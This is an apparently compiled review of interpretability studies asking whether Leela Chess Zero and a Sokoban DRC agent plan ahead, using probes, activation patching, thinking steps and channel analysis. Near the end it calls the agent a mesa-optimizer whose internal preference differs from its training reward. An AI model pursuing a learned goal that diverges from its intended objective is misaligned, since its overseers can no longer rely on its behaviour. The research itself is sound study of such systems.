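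The evidence comes from the 200 squares. Wherever the rule and the agent agree, a planner and a follower of the rule would make the same move, so success there cannot distinguish them. *Controversial stimuli* (2019), a study of neural networks as models of human vision, recommends testing people on images that two models classify differently, because any response must count against at least one model. Similar reasoning supports Jenner and colleagues' use of a weak network to select chess puzzles, and scoring the corridor example only at the steps where the map rule gives just a guess.

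The rule scores zero on disagreements by definition. A random guess among the three directions the rule did not pick would be right a third of the time, so 33% is a better reference point for the 60% than zero. The probe should also train on all the squares, because one trained only on disagreements would learn to avoid the rule's answer. The 200 squares are also not 200 independent tests if several belong to the route of one box, since the probe may get all of those right or all of them wrong.

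Disagreements also depend on what the agent happens to do. Sion instead builds pairs of cases that match in everything the rule uses but have different correct answers, so the rule can be right at most half the time, an approach similar to Jiang's matching of bracket strings. When Sion applied this method to the maze task, an improved probe scored 52.1%, not significantly better than the rule's maximum of 50%.

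However researchers choose the cases, the result holds only for the rule they used. An agent that kept passages clear by learned habit could produce as large a conditional gain as one that worked out the consequences of each push.

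## Learned patterns or calculation: tests on hard chess positions

A probe can read future moves from a network that recognises multi-move patterns, just as it can from one that calculates, so a better baseline for the chess probe cannot show which kind of network Leela is. Unusual positions might, because a network that calculates should handle combinations absent from its training and encode some information about how a line ends as well as how it starts.

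### Confidence as a test of calculation

p.b. (2024), in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested the second expectation by comparing Leela's two outputs, its choice of move and its estimate of the chances of a win, draw or loss. If Leela picks the first move of a mating combination because it has calculated the mate, it should also rate the position as almost certainly won. If the move only fits a familiar pattern, the estimate could stay moderate or even low.

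The test positions were composed problems, which people invent as puzzles instead of taking them from games. They are unusual for a network trained on games, and composers try to make the solutions hard to guess. p.b. scraped 193,704 problems from the website of the Schwalbe, a German chess composition association. After removing the many with made-up rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish, p.b. had 54,424 problems, all with White to move and win. In many of these, White is so far ahead that several moves win and the hard part is finding the fastest win, which Leela was not trained to do. p.b. therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 are mates in fewer than ten moves.

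Leela found the right first move in slightly more than half of the mate problems. It solved the deeper mates more often than the shallow ones, the reverse of what p.b. expected from a network that has to calculate its way to the mate. Its estimated chance of winning averaged about 40% on the mates it solved, whatever their depth, and was about 30% when it missed the winning move. Even among the problems Leela solved, the estimate fell to zero once White was far enough behind in material, although White was winning in every one.

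The result on depth is weaker evidence than it looks. Chess players count only the winner's moves, so a mate in n takes 2n − 1 turns, and a mate in four takes seven. If Leela can follow a line for only a few turns, it can find neither a mate in five nor a mate in eight, so the difference in depth shouldn't matter. Short mates are a fairer test, but p.b. suspects that their first moves are more surprising, because the composer has fewer later moves in which to hide the point of the problem. The estimates of winning are stronger evidence, and they seem to rule out a network that regularly finds these mates and relies on them in its estimates.

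Jenner replied under the post that he thought the problems were so hard that Leela often did not "know what's going on" and found the first move partly by luck, because it looked natural. His team had guarded against this by discarding puzzles that a much weaker network could solve. He predicted that the weak network would give p.b.'s winning moves a fair amount of probability, that Leela would be much less confident on these problems than on his team's puzzles, and that it would often go wrong later in the line even after a correct first move. He also expected his team's interventions to have smaller effects on p.b.'s problems, and offered to check these predictions if p.b. shared the data.

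p.b. had considered using a weak network as a filter and decided against it. Critics could then say that the remaining problems were selected to be hard for networks of this type, so a larger network's failure on them would prove little. Both choices have a cost. p.b.'s set probably includes lucky guesses, which pull down the average confidence of the "solved" group. Jenner's includes only puzzles on which Leela already gives the right moves at least 50%, so it cannot show how often look-ahead fails or is absent.

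p.b. also argued that a network moving from patterns towards a search algorithm should reach a point where it sheds stored knowledge, since the algorithm makes much of it unnecessary. Small networks do this on toy tasks, but p.b. doubts that Leela has. Jenner agreed that most of Leela's parameters probably store knowledge and patterns, though he did not see why there had to be a turning point. By the end he could not think of an experiment on which the two of them would clearly predict different results. p.b. suggested retraining Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to get one king mated, because patterns learned from ordinary games should be useless there. Jenner expected Leela to learn them faster than a new network would, but mostly thanks to something closer to pattern recognition, so the result would not have divided them.

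p.b. concedes that the data also fit a mixture in which patterns do most of the work and look-ahead occasionally helps. Yet p.b. also considers it ruled out that calculation accounts for a substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles. The second claim goes too far, since it generalises from one unusual kind of problem. Jenner objected to it on similar grounds, while finding it quite plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength.

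### Longer lines and second choices

Jenner and his team traced a single line of play for three turns. Cruz extended their methods to the fifth and seventh turns, and to positions where Leela has two leading candidates for the first move.

On seven-turn puzzles in which only the first two moves share a landing square, the probe's accuracy drops with each more distant move, and for the seventh it is only slightly better than that of a probe on a randomly initialised network. Patching the seventh move's landing square has a small effect on Leela's choice, and Cruz concludes that the seventh move is close to the limit of what Leela can process. The evidence is stronger for the fifth move, since patching its landing square makes Leela noticeably less likely to choose the right first move in most types of five-turn puzzle.

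The size of the effect depends heavily on which squares the moves land on. In a run of three successive moves, the third move's square matters most when the first two moves land on the same square, as in a sacrifice and recapture, and the third lands elsewhere. It matters less when all three squares differ, and least when the last two are the same. Cruz found this order for turns one to three and three to five, and roughly for turns five to seven. Jenner and colleagues had found that attention head L12H12 carries information from the third move's square to the first, and in some of the longer lines it also carries information from the fifth move's square.

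The mechanism works the same way two turns later, which counts against one version of the pattern account, in which Leela has learned each combination separately, with its own machinery for each depth. A general method needs reusable parts like this, but a good pattern recogniser might also build them if it chained short patterns such as "sacrifice, recapture, follow-up". The head L12H12 is most active in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17 is more active in other lines. This looks more like a set of specialised tools than one procedure for following moves. Cruz does not claim to have settled whether the behaviour is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

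Cruz filtered the seven-turn puzzles less strictly than the shorter ones. For three and five turns, Cruz reused the puzzles of Jenner and colleagues, with their weak-network filter, and kept their method for choosing altered boards and their comparison with a random network. Seven-turn puzzles are scarcer. To get 2,200 of them, Cruz let the weak network assign the right first move a probability of up to 20%, instead of 5%, and dropped the requirement that the opponent's reply be obvious. The seventh-move results therefore come from an easier set, in which patterns available to a small network could matter more. Cruz also did not compare the probe with one trained on the board and the first move, so some of the accuracy on distant moves may come from regularities in the puzzles.

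To find positions where Leela hesitated between two first moves, Cruz searched about four million Lichess puzzles and found 609 that met the conditions. Leela had to give each move a probability of at least 30%, and each had to lead to a clear reply and follow-up. The line could not be a mate, and the important squares had to be different. Cruz also returned the weak-network limits to their usual values. Cruz then patched squares belonging to one line and measured the effect on the other. Patching the square where the second line's follow-up would land often made Leela more likely to play the first line, and vice versa.

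So Leela can represent the continuations of two candidate moves at once, which Jenner's published experiments had not shown. This rules out a network that only ever follows one line, but it does not quite amount to search. Leela's move probabilities must add up to one, so anything that makes one of two leading moves less attractive will raise the other's probability, even if the network never compares where the two lines end. Recognising two patterns side by side would produce the same effect. The effects are also fairly small, and the groups that Cruz plots contain between 36 and 111 puzzles.

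Cruz also built a few positions by hand in which two different first moves each force mate on the next turn, because none of the Lichess puzzles had this feature. Leela sometimes chose neither mate, even in fairly simple positions. Cruz suspects that such positions are so rare that they never appeared in Leela's training. This is hard to check with the Lichess puzzles, which are selected for having one good move at a time. A network that calculated freely should still have found a mate, so these failures fit p.b.'s account, but a few invented positions are weak evidence.

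### Solutions that the network drops

Both p.b. and Jenner assumed that if Leela works out a winning line, it will play it. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that this is often untrue, and they investigate why in the current version, from November 2026.

Passing an intermediate layer's activations to the output, with everything the later layers would add switched off, shows which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped early. In some puzzles, the right move ranks first in the middle layers but not in the final output. In one puzzle, the solution is a rook sacrifice, which is far ahead from layer 4 to layer 13 and peaks at a probability of 88%. The final layer cuts this to 12% and ranks two other rook moves higher, both of which give up no material and leave the game roughly level.

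Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 such "forgotten" puzzles, applying the weak-network filter and requiring Leela to give each later move of the solution at least 50% probability once it reaches the position. They then repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues. A probe predicted the third move of the solution with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves. A probe on a random network also does worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap is due to harder positions.

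Patching still affects the right move, even though Leela no longer chooses it. By the study's criterion, look-ahead is present if patching the third move's landing square lowers the right move's log odds more than 95% of patches on random squares do. Of the 5,597 usable forgotten puzzles, 85.9% met this criterion, while about 5% would be expected to by chance.

They also checked whether the middle layers depended on look-ahead for the solution. They took 2,068 puzzles that met the criterion and in which the right move still led at the second-to-last layer, and zeroed the one entry in L12H12 that links the third move's square to the first move's. The right move lost its lead in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed the other 4,095 entries together. When they zeroed both the original entry and the matching entry in a second head, L13H3, the figure rose to 44.4%. These figures are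 lower bounds on the dependence, since the information may travel by other routes. But the right move kept its lead in more than half of the puzzles even with both entries zeroed, and in some of those the middle layers may have favored a forcing move for simpler reasons.

In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned preference for safe play that takes over in the last layers. To test this explanation, they took hand-written scores from an old version of Stockfish, such as one for the opponent's threats. Using ordinary game positions, they found the direction in Leela's activations that makes its chosen moves reduce those threats. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction at the second-to-last layer raised the share of puzzles solved in a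 general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 gained and 129 lost. With the same setting, which was chosen without looking at the forgotten puzzles, Leela solved 71.7% of them.

The recovery is good evidence that something like a safety preference keeps the solution from reaching the output. It is weaker evidence that the recovered move came from calculation, because a general push towards aggressive moves would also solve many puzzles whose answer is a sacrifice. The intervention also solved 34.4% of the puzzles whose solution had never ranked first at any layer. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether their directions simply favour captures, checks and sacrifices, and found that this explains part of the effect but not all of it.

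In the forgotten puzzles, the probe decodes a third move that Leela will never get to play, because Leela rejects the first move leading to it. Probe studies usually treat a decoded move as one the network intends to play. Leela still represents this continuation, and disturbing that information changes the probability of the right move. The probe's accuracy is similar on the two sets of puzzles (79% and 90%), although Leela's behaviour on them is opposite.

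How much this matters for a probe depends on its labels. The chess probe is scored against the best line, so it can be right about a line that Leela never plays. A Sokoban probe scored against the agent's later behaviour would instead be marked wrong for decoding a real plan that the agent then overrode. High accuracy on the best line is therefore poor evidence of what a network will do, and a probe that predicts later behaviour badly is poor evidence that the network had no plan. The forgotten puzzles do not show whether Leela relies on learned patterns or calculation, because a line it recognised and then overrode would look the same as one it calculated and then overrode. They do show that a represented line can affect the output without determining it.

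### What low confidence means

The forgotten puzzles also weaken p.b.'s test. Sandmann and colleagues recorded Leela's estimated chance of winning in the puzzle position and again after the right move.

| Puzzles | Chance of winning at the puzzle position | After the right move |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 88.6% |

Leela shows clear signs of look-ahead on forgotten puzzles even though its confidence is low. In the rook sacrifice, it estimates its chance of winning at 4.5% at the start and 97.9% after the sacrifice is played. By p.b.'s reasoning, the low first estimate would be a sign that Leela had not found the win, but the middle layers preferred the winning move throughout.

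The explanation lies in what the estimate is for. Leela learned it from the results of games, so it should reflect how things will probably go given the moves Leela tends to play. For a position s and moves m, a consistent estimate satisfies

V(s) = Σ π(m | s) · V(s after m)

where π(m | s) is the probability that Leela gives each move and V is the chance of winning. Sandmann and colleagues computed the right-hand side for the forgotten puzzles and got 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. More than half of it came from the right move alone, which Leela plays 16.9% of the time on average.

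p.b.'s figures may have a similar origin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the winning move leads to a position Leela rates at 80% and every other move to one it rates at 5%. If Leela gives the winning move 45%, the estimate is 0.45 × 0.80 + 0.55 × 0.05, or about 39%. If it gives that move 33%, the estimate is about 30%. These are p.b.'s two averages, and they follow from a modest difference in how much Leela likes the right move. The estimate thus adds little to the move probabilities, whatever process produced them.

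The 63.0% on solved puzzles agrees with Jenner's prediction that Leela would be more confident on his team's kind of puzzle. It isn't independent confirmation, because those puzzles include only ones where Leela gives the right move a probability of at least 50%, and a high probability on a winning move raises the estimate by itself. p.b.'s test still has some force. A network that had fully calculated a forced mate and used the result to choose its move would put nearly all its probability on the first move and rate the position as won. Leela does not do this on composed problems. The test cannot exclude look-ahead that finds the win but is outweighed by a preference for safety or material, which might also explain why Leela's estimate falls to zero when White is far behind.

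### A gap in the training data

All of these studies examine a finished network, and nobody can be sure which combinations appeared in Leela's training data. p.b. thought that clear proof would require either control over the training data or much more powerful interpretability methods.

One way round this is to test networks on positions that are very unlikely to have been in the training data. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) sorts its test positions by how far they are from ordinary play, and the furthest are positions that strong players would rarely or never reach. Memorised openings and standard endgames are useless in such positions. But a network that looks ahead also relies on learned judgements of which moves are plausible and which positions are good, and those fail too if the board is strange enough.

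Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's best moves on about 528 million positions. They first removed from the training data every position that can only arise through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens. On ordinary puzzles, the network's first choice matched Stockfish's 70.5% of the time, and it completed the whole solution 58.8% of the time. On puzzles of the removed kind, these figures were 67.7% and 54.7%. On artificial boards crowded with up to 15 knights and several rooks, it still made legal moves 90.2% of the time but matched Stockfish's choice only 2.0% of the time.

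The small drop rules out a network that merely looks up stored positions. It is weaker evidence about multi-move patterns, because a third queen moves like the first two and most tactics still work after it is added. Mészáros and colleagues removed types of material, but the dispute over Leela is about types of combination. The network's collapse on the crowded boards suggests that it calculates little there, since a few turns of accurate calculation would often have helped. But those boards were so unfamiliar that the network may no longer have represented them properly.

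A test of calculation would withhold from the training data one way of combining familiar pieces and short-range tactics. p.b.'s example of the bishop that drops back to h6 and refutes the knight sacrifice would suit this. Researchers could train one network on all the data and a second on data that excludes this defence against this attack but includes many bishops blocking checks in other settings. They would then test both networks on pairs of boards that are nearly identical, except that in one of them the bishop can reach h6 and the sacrifice fails.

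The second network will play the sacrifice on both boards if it relies on the pattern, but only where the sacrifice works, and about as reliably as the first network, if it calculates. Experimenters could then widen the gap in the data from this one defence to any piece blocking any rook's check. How quickly performance falls as the gap widens would show where a network lies on Jenner's spectrum.

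The filtering would be laborious. Leela learned from the results of tree searches, which explore lines that nobody plays, so researchers would have to remove both the games in which the missing defence occurred and the positions whose search results depend on it. The network would also have to be strong enough to look ahead, which rules out small networks that take less compute to train.

The researchers should examine the intermediate layers as well as the final move. If the second network plays the unsound sacrifice, it may never have found the bishop's defence, or it may have found it in the middle layers before a bias toward attacking moves overrode it in the final layers. Probing and patching the h6 square on the new combination would help distinguish these cases. If the network moves information about the defence from h6 to g6 and the combination was absent from its training data, a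 stored pattern for that combination cannot be the reason.

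## Sokoban results that point to search: thinking time, levels that punish the obvious push, and interventions

Leela makes a single pass per move, so researchers cannot give it more time to compute. The DRC agent has a memory, so it keeps computing if researchers make it wait at the start of a game, running three ticks for each move it skips. These enforced pauses, called thinking steps, let researchers test whether the decoded future improves while the board stays the same, a test that was not possible in the chess studies.

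### Thinking steps

A static predictor is a function of the present board. Write x for the board and q for the predictor. While the agent stands still, x does not change, so q(x) does not change either, however many ticks pass. The agent's memory g does change, because each tick computes it from the board and from its own previous value:

g_n = f(x, g_{n−1})

No new information about the level arrives during these ticks, so if a probe predicts the future better from g_15 than from g_3, the network's computation in between must have made that future easier to decode.

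Bush and colleagues held their agent still for the first five moves of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 ticks, and applied their one-square probes after every tick. The probes' macro F1 rose over the ticks in all three layers, for both the agent's steps and the box pushes. They interpret this as the agent refining its plan by searching further.

F1 can rise without the plan getting better. The labels record what the agent went on to do, so the score would also rise if the agent wavered between two equally good routes and slowly settled on one. But the agent also plays better after a pause. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that six thinking steps raised their agent's success rate by 4.7%, with a slight drop beyond 16 steps. On levels it solves only with the pause, the agent otherwise pushes its first box onto a target about four moves too early.

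A fixed rule that takes time to spread across the board could produce the same rise. Detailed information moves only one square per layer in the DRC agent, so it can travel at most nine squares per move. A shortcut also gives each layer averages and maxima over the whole board, but these carry little information about where things are. For example, a rule could start at each target and mark the open floor leading back from it. On a winding level, the marks would need several moves to reach a distant box, and the probe would improve as they spread, even though the agent had compared no alternatives. The rise during thinking steps therefore rules out a rule that gets the answer from the layout immediately, but not one that spreads across the board over several moves.

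The earliest ticks are also hard to interpret. The memory contains nothing about the level when the game begins, and Bush and colleagues trained their probes on activations from the last tick of each move in ordinary play. Part of the early rise may come from the memory filling up and starting to resemble those activations.

### Does the benefit arrive with the plan?

For each of the 50 snapshots from early in training, Bush and colleagues also counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent solved with five thinking steps but not without them. This number and the probes' macro F1 rose together. Snapshots benefited reliably from the thinking steps only once the probes could decode the future well from the last layer. The snapshots whose decoded plans improved most during the thinking steps also gained more solved levels from them.

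This is what one would expect if the extra time improves the decoded plan. The 50 data points are weaker evidence than they might seem, because they all come from one training run, in which nearly everything about the agent was improving. A stronger agent also behaves more regularly, which makes its future easier for any probe to predict.

An agent's decoded plan can improve with thinking time even when its solve rate barely rises. In a smaller experiment, Bush and colleagues trained an agent with a single layer that runs nine times per move. Its decoded plan also improves over five thinking steps, but those steps let it solve only 0.8% more medium-difficulty levels, compared with 5.3% more for an agent with nine layers that run once per move.

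### Agents that stall

The DRC agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it was without touching a box, although every move carries a small penalty. These cycles give it extra computation, and they are perhaps the best evidence that the extra computation matters. Taufeeque and colleagues collected 13,702 cycles on medium-difficulty levels and found that most began in the first five moves.

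If the agent walks in circles to gain time, a forced pause should make the circles unnecessary. Six thinking steps removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another experiment, the researchers made the agent stand still when it was about to start a cycle, for as many moves as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed its original route for 30 moves or more. They also retrained the agent with an option to stand still at a lower penalty than walking. The lower this penalty was, the more often the agent stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time spent stalling stayed roughly constant.

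The probe results are similar. At the start of a cycle, the F1 for box directions averaged 51%, compared with 68% at other moments equally far into a game. F1 then rose by 0.96 points per move during cycles and 0.60 points per move outside them. Some of this difference may come from the lower starting F1, which leaves more room to improve, because the researchers matched the moments by move number and not by F1. A predictor that depended only on the board would gain nothing from the delay, and training with the penalty should have eliminated the cycles.

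### Levels that punish the obvious push

Bush and colleagues built a set of levels in which the obvious push makes the level unsolvable. A box stands next to a target in the only entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor, so the agent can never reach the far box. To solve the level, the agent has to push the near box out of the way first.

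The rule "push boxes onto neighbouring targets" fails on every "Cutoff" level. On 200 such levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, the agent solved none when it had to move at once and the vast majority when it had thinking steps first. Whatever the agent does during those steps changes the move it would otherwise have made.

A companion set varied the length of the corridor, with 80 levels of each length. The table gives the number of thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half the levels of each length.

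| Corridor length (squares) | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

Every four extra squares add about one thinking step, so the process runs at a little under half the maximum speed. The decoded plans suggest that this process extends a walking route. In examples with 14-square corridors, the agent's plan at the third tick is to push the near box straight onto the target. Over the next ticks, a walking route grows backwards from the far box towards the entrance. Once the route reaches the target there, the plan for the near box changes and the agent pushes it aside.

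A spreading rule would also take longer in a longer corridor, so the timing alone does not show that the agent uses this route. Bush and colleagues therefore wrote the missing part of the plan into the agent's memory and gave the agent no thinking steps. In one version, they added the probe's vector for stepping into the corridor at the entrance square. In another, they added the vector for pushing the near box aside at that box's square. Both could make the agent solve levels it otherwise fails, though their success depended on the layer.

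Writing in the box push nearly gives the agent the answer, because that is the push it has to make next. Writing in the step into the corridor is more informative, because it supplies a fact about a later move and the agent must still work out that it must not block the way. In layer 2, the corridor-step vector worked very well, while the box-push vector did no better than a random one. In layer 3, the box-push vector worked much better than the corridor-step vector. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent detects conflicts between its walking route and its box routes in layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3, and revises the box routes in layer 3.

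A learned rule against pushing a box onto a square the agent will need to walk through could still do the last part. But this rule takes a future step as its input, so an agent that applies it chooses its current push because of a later move it has represented, which is look-ahead as defined here. The Cutoff levels do not show that the agent compares several complete solutions.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

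The Cutoff interventions help the agent play well. Bush and colleagues also tried to make it play badly, by steering it onto a long route in levels where it would otherwise take a short one. In one set of 200 levels the routes were for the agent, and in another they were for a box. At every move, the researchers added the vector for NEVER to the squares along the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or box had set off along it. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

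As a control, they did the same with vectors from five untrained, random probes. The table shows success rates, with the standard deviation across those five probes.

| Layer | Agent route: trained | Agent route: random | Box route: trained | Box route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 56.2% | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 72.7% | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% (± 37.9) | 80.6% | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

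The trained vectors outperform the random control vectors everywhere, but the control still succeeds about 30% of the time and varies widely, and Bush and colleagues do not explain why. The reason is probably that the levels have only two routes, so anything that makes the short one unattractive counts as a success if the agent can still finish the level. A random vector can do this by disturbing the right squares, even if it does not represent "never".

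Whether a random vector works depends far more on the vector than on the level, because the researchers add the same few vectors in all 200 levels. In the 32 dimensions of a square's memory, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.18 with any given direction, positive or negative. About half of them point slightly towards NEVER and half slightly away from it, so some may work nearly every time and others almost never. For example, five made-up success rates of 95%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 5% have a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 38%, almost exactly the figures for agent routes in layer 3.

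With only five draws, the standard error of that mean is about 17 points, so the true average for random vectors could be from close to zero to around 60%. Some random vectors may steer the agent almost as well as the trained ones. The comparison is weakest for box routes in layer 1, where 56.2% is less than two standard deviations above the control, and clearest for box routes in layer 3, where random vectors hardly ever work. Testing a few hundred random vectors would take little compute and would settle the question.

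In another experiment, Bush and colleagues left out the NEVER vectors and added only the direction vectors. Success fell in both sets of levels, but much more for agent routes than for box routes. They conclude that the agent chooses its own path largely by avoiding certain squares and plans box routes differently.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harsher test in 2024. They used standard hard levels instead of handmade ones and changed the plan at single moves. They also replaced simple addition with an edit that is only as large as it needs to be:

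h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p)

Here p is the probe's vector for the desired direction and α is the target score. If the score is already that high, the researchers leave it unchanged. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

The edit redirected a box in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if a success means that any of the three alternative directions worked without leading to an obvious dead end. For the agent's own steps, the rates were only 7.1% and 20.7%. The high rates that Bush and colleagues report for agent routes therefore depend heavily on levels where both routes are open and the agent has no box to push on the way. Box directions are the better candidate for a plan that the agent follows. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped intervening, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

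### What removing a direction can show

All of these interventions add something to the activations, so they test whether a represented move is enough to change behaviour. To find out whether the network needs the information, researchers often do the opposite and delete the direction that a probe has found. With ŵ as the probe's direction, scaled to length one, the edit is

h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

When researchers delete information from a network and its performance collapses, they conclude that the network relied on that information. If performance doesn't change, they conclude that it did not. In the June 2026 paper on refitting probes, Jiang shows that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion usually leaves the information in place.

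Suppose a network stores the same fact y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction gives (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new one trained on the edited activations reads y from the second copy without any loss. The network's performance collapses if the rest of the network uses the first copy and is unchanged if it uses the second, although the information is still there in both cases.

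Jiang trained new probes after deleting one direction in small networks that tracked brackets, parity or the order of operations. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. On the bracket task, the deletion reduced a transformer's accuracy by close to a third, but a new probe still predicted the answer perfectly. On the other two tasks, the deletion reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, which might suggest that the networks did not use the information.

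To test necessity properly, Jiang deleted one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe could beat chance or the number of directions reached a limit. On the two tasks where a single deletion had seemed harmless, this removed 78% to 98% of the networks' accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. Deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4%. However, the method removes only what a linear probe can detect, and in one training run the network still solved the task after the probes had fallen to chance.

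Nobody has run this test on the Sokoban agents, but it suggests caution about experiments that delete a direction, such as the one for LEFT, from one layer and find that the agent still pushes left. A small drop in left pushes would show that the agent can do without that copy of the direction, while a large drop would show that it is sensitive to it. Spare copies are to be expected given how the DRC agent stores its plans.

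### Reading the plan without a probe

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a DRC agent's hidden state directly instead of using probes. The agent had trained for two billion moves. Its hidden state has 32 channels in each of three layers, and each channel is a map of the board with one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59, which they call path channels, track future paths.

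Twenty of the path channels track boxes, each for one direction. If a "push right" channel is active on a square, a box on that square will at some point be pushed right. Ten more do the same for the agent's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. Each direction has three to six box channels spread over the layers, so deleting channels in one place would leave others intact.

The extra channels have at least two uses. They let the network extend a route by several squares in one move, since each layer can add one square. They also separate near moves from distant ones. When two boxes must cross the same square in different directions at different times, a "long-term" channel holds the later push until the first box has gone through, and then a "short-term" channel takes it over. A static map of the layout should not change at that moment.

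Taufeeque and colleagues checked their labels in several ways. Simple features of the current board at each square, such as whether it holds a box or an empty target, had correlations below 20% with every channel. With the future moves added, the correlation averaged 66% for the box channels. When they wiped the path channels' memory between moves, the share of medium-difficulty levels that the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, and wiping a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. Editing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the earlier probe's 82.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probe had also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

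### How the network draws a route

Because each channel has a readable meaning, the weights that connect channels can be interpreted too. In a convolutional network, these weights form small grids called kernels, which the network applies in the same way at every square. Taufeeque and colleagues used the kernels to work out how a route forms.

The network starts a path at both ends. The kernels that process the board image activate path channels next to boxes, the agent and targets. For example, in a row of seven squares with a box on square 2 and a target on square 6, the "push right" channel activates at square 2, where the box could start moving, and at square 5, from which a push would land the box on the target.

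Other kernels, which the paper calls plan-extension kernels, then lengthen these fragments. One set carries activity forwards in the channel's direction and another carries it backwards. After one step, square 3 becomes active from the left and square 4 from the right, which completes the route of pushing right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5. The kernels in effect encode that a box pushed right ends up one square to the right. That is part of a model of how the game works, though nobody built such a model into the network.

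The extension would overshoot onto squares 1 and 6, but signals from the box and the target cancel it there. Walls have a similar effect. If the way ahead is blocked, weaker kernels pass the activity to a channel for a different direction, so the route turns. The straight kernels have larger weights, so routes tend to go straight for as long as they can.

The network needs another mechanism to handle dead ends. In a 20×20 level that Taufeeque and colleagues designed, the route growing back from the target reaches a junction and continues straight, because the kernels that extend a route straight are stronger than those that turn it. It then hits a wall, turns, and hits another. The second wall produces strong negative activity, which the same kernels that extended the route carry back along it. This weakens the branch until the other branch from the junction takes over and joins the route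 growing from the box.

They tested this by forcing the negative values at the second wall to be positive. The network then drew its route straight through the wall. They repeated the edit on cases, taken from 512 levels, where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. The edit prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions.

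When two routes for the same box survive, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on each square, so a small difference between them quickly grows until one direction dominates. In a level with two equally good routes, one disappeared within about two moves. When the researchers cut the connections between these channels, both routes stayed active.

The winning box route then passes to the agent's channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. Four more channels pick out the next step at the agent's position, and another four broadcast it over the whole board for the output layer. Editing this last group changed the agent's next action in 99.7% of cases. This arrangement fits the poor results of probes for the action n steps ahead.

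### Which parts count as search

On this account, the objection about a slowly spreading rule was partly right. The network repeatedly applies fixed local rules, and the plan improves during thinking steps because these rules need time to cross the board. But textbook search methods also repeat a fixed rule. Whether the process is search depends on whether the rules spread candidate moves and whether the network drops candidates because of where they lead.

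For the route of a single box, both conditions seem to hold. The network extends several partial routes at once, from both ends, and abandons one when it runs into a wall. The edit at the wall is the best evidence, because it changes only the apparent outcome of a branch and the network then keeps that branch. Learned patterns of whole routes explain this poorly, because the same kernels work at distances that never occurred in training. The agent trained on 10×10 boards and fails on simple zigzag levels larger than 15×15, where the activity fades before the two ends meet. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of the dead-end level.

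The network compares complete routes much more crudely than ordinary search does. Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one, whose activity was stronger on reaching the target. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter one. The network therefore chooses whichever route connects first or most strongly, and it usually chooses short routes only because they take less time to draw. Search algorithms normally keep a separate estimate of how good each option is, but here the strength of the activity serves as both the route and its score.

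This may be why the group's earlier study found no sign of explicit search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a representation of each plan's value but did not find one. The thinking time a level required was also unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined to solve it. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. A network that draws many routes in parallel would not necessarily need more time on levels where A*, which examines positions one at a time, must examine many.

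It is less clear whether the agent searches over solutions to a whole level. A computer can easily find a route for one box through a maze, but Sokoban is hard because the boxes get in each other's way and the order of pushes matters. In selected examples from handmade levels, Bush and colleagues show the agent assigning two boxes to the same target and then reassigning one, and redrawing a route after a new wall blocks the old one. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent switched to it in three of their five examples and kept to the longer route in the other two, which might happen if a finished route suppresses alternatives.

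Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless describe the agent as a "mesa-optimizer", a term from AI safety for a trained system that itself pursues a goal by optimising. They point out that its internal preference differs slightly from its training reward, because the reward penalises every move but the path channels do not record route length. They also trained four more agents from different random starting points, and these developed similar channels and kernels.

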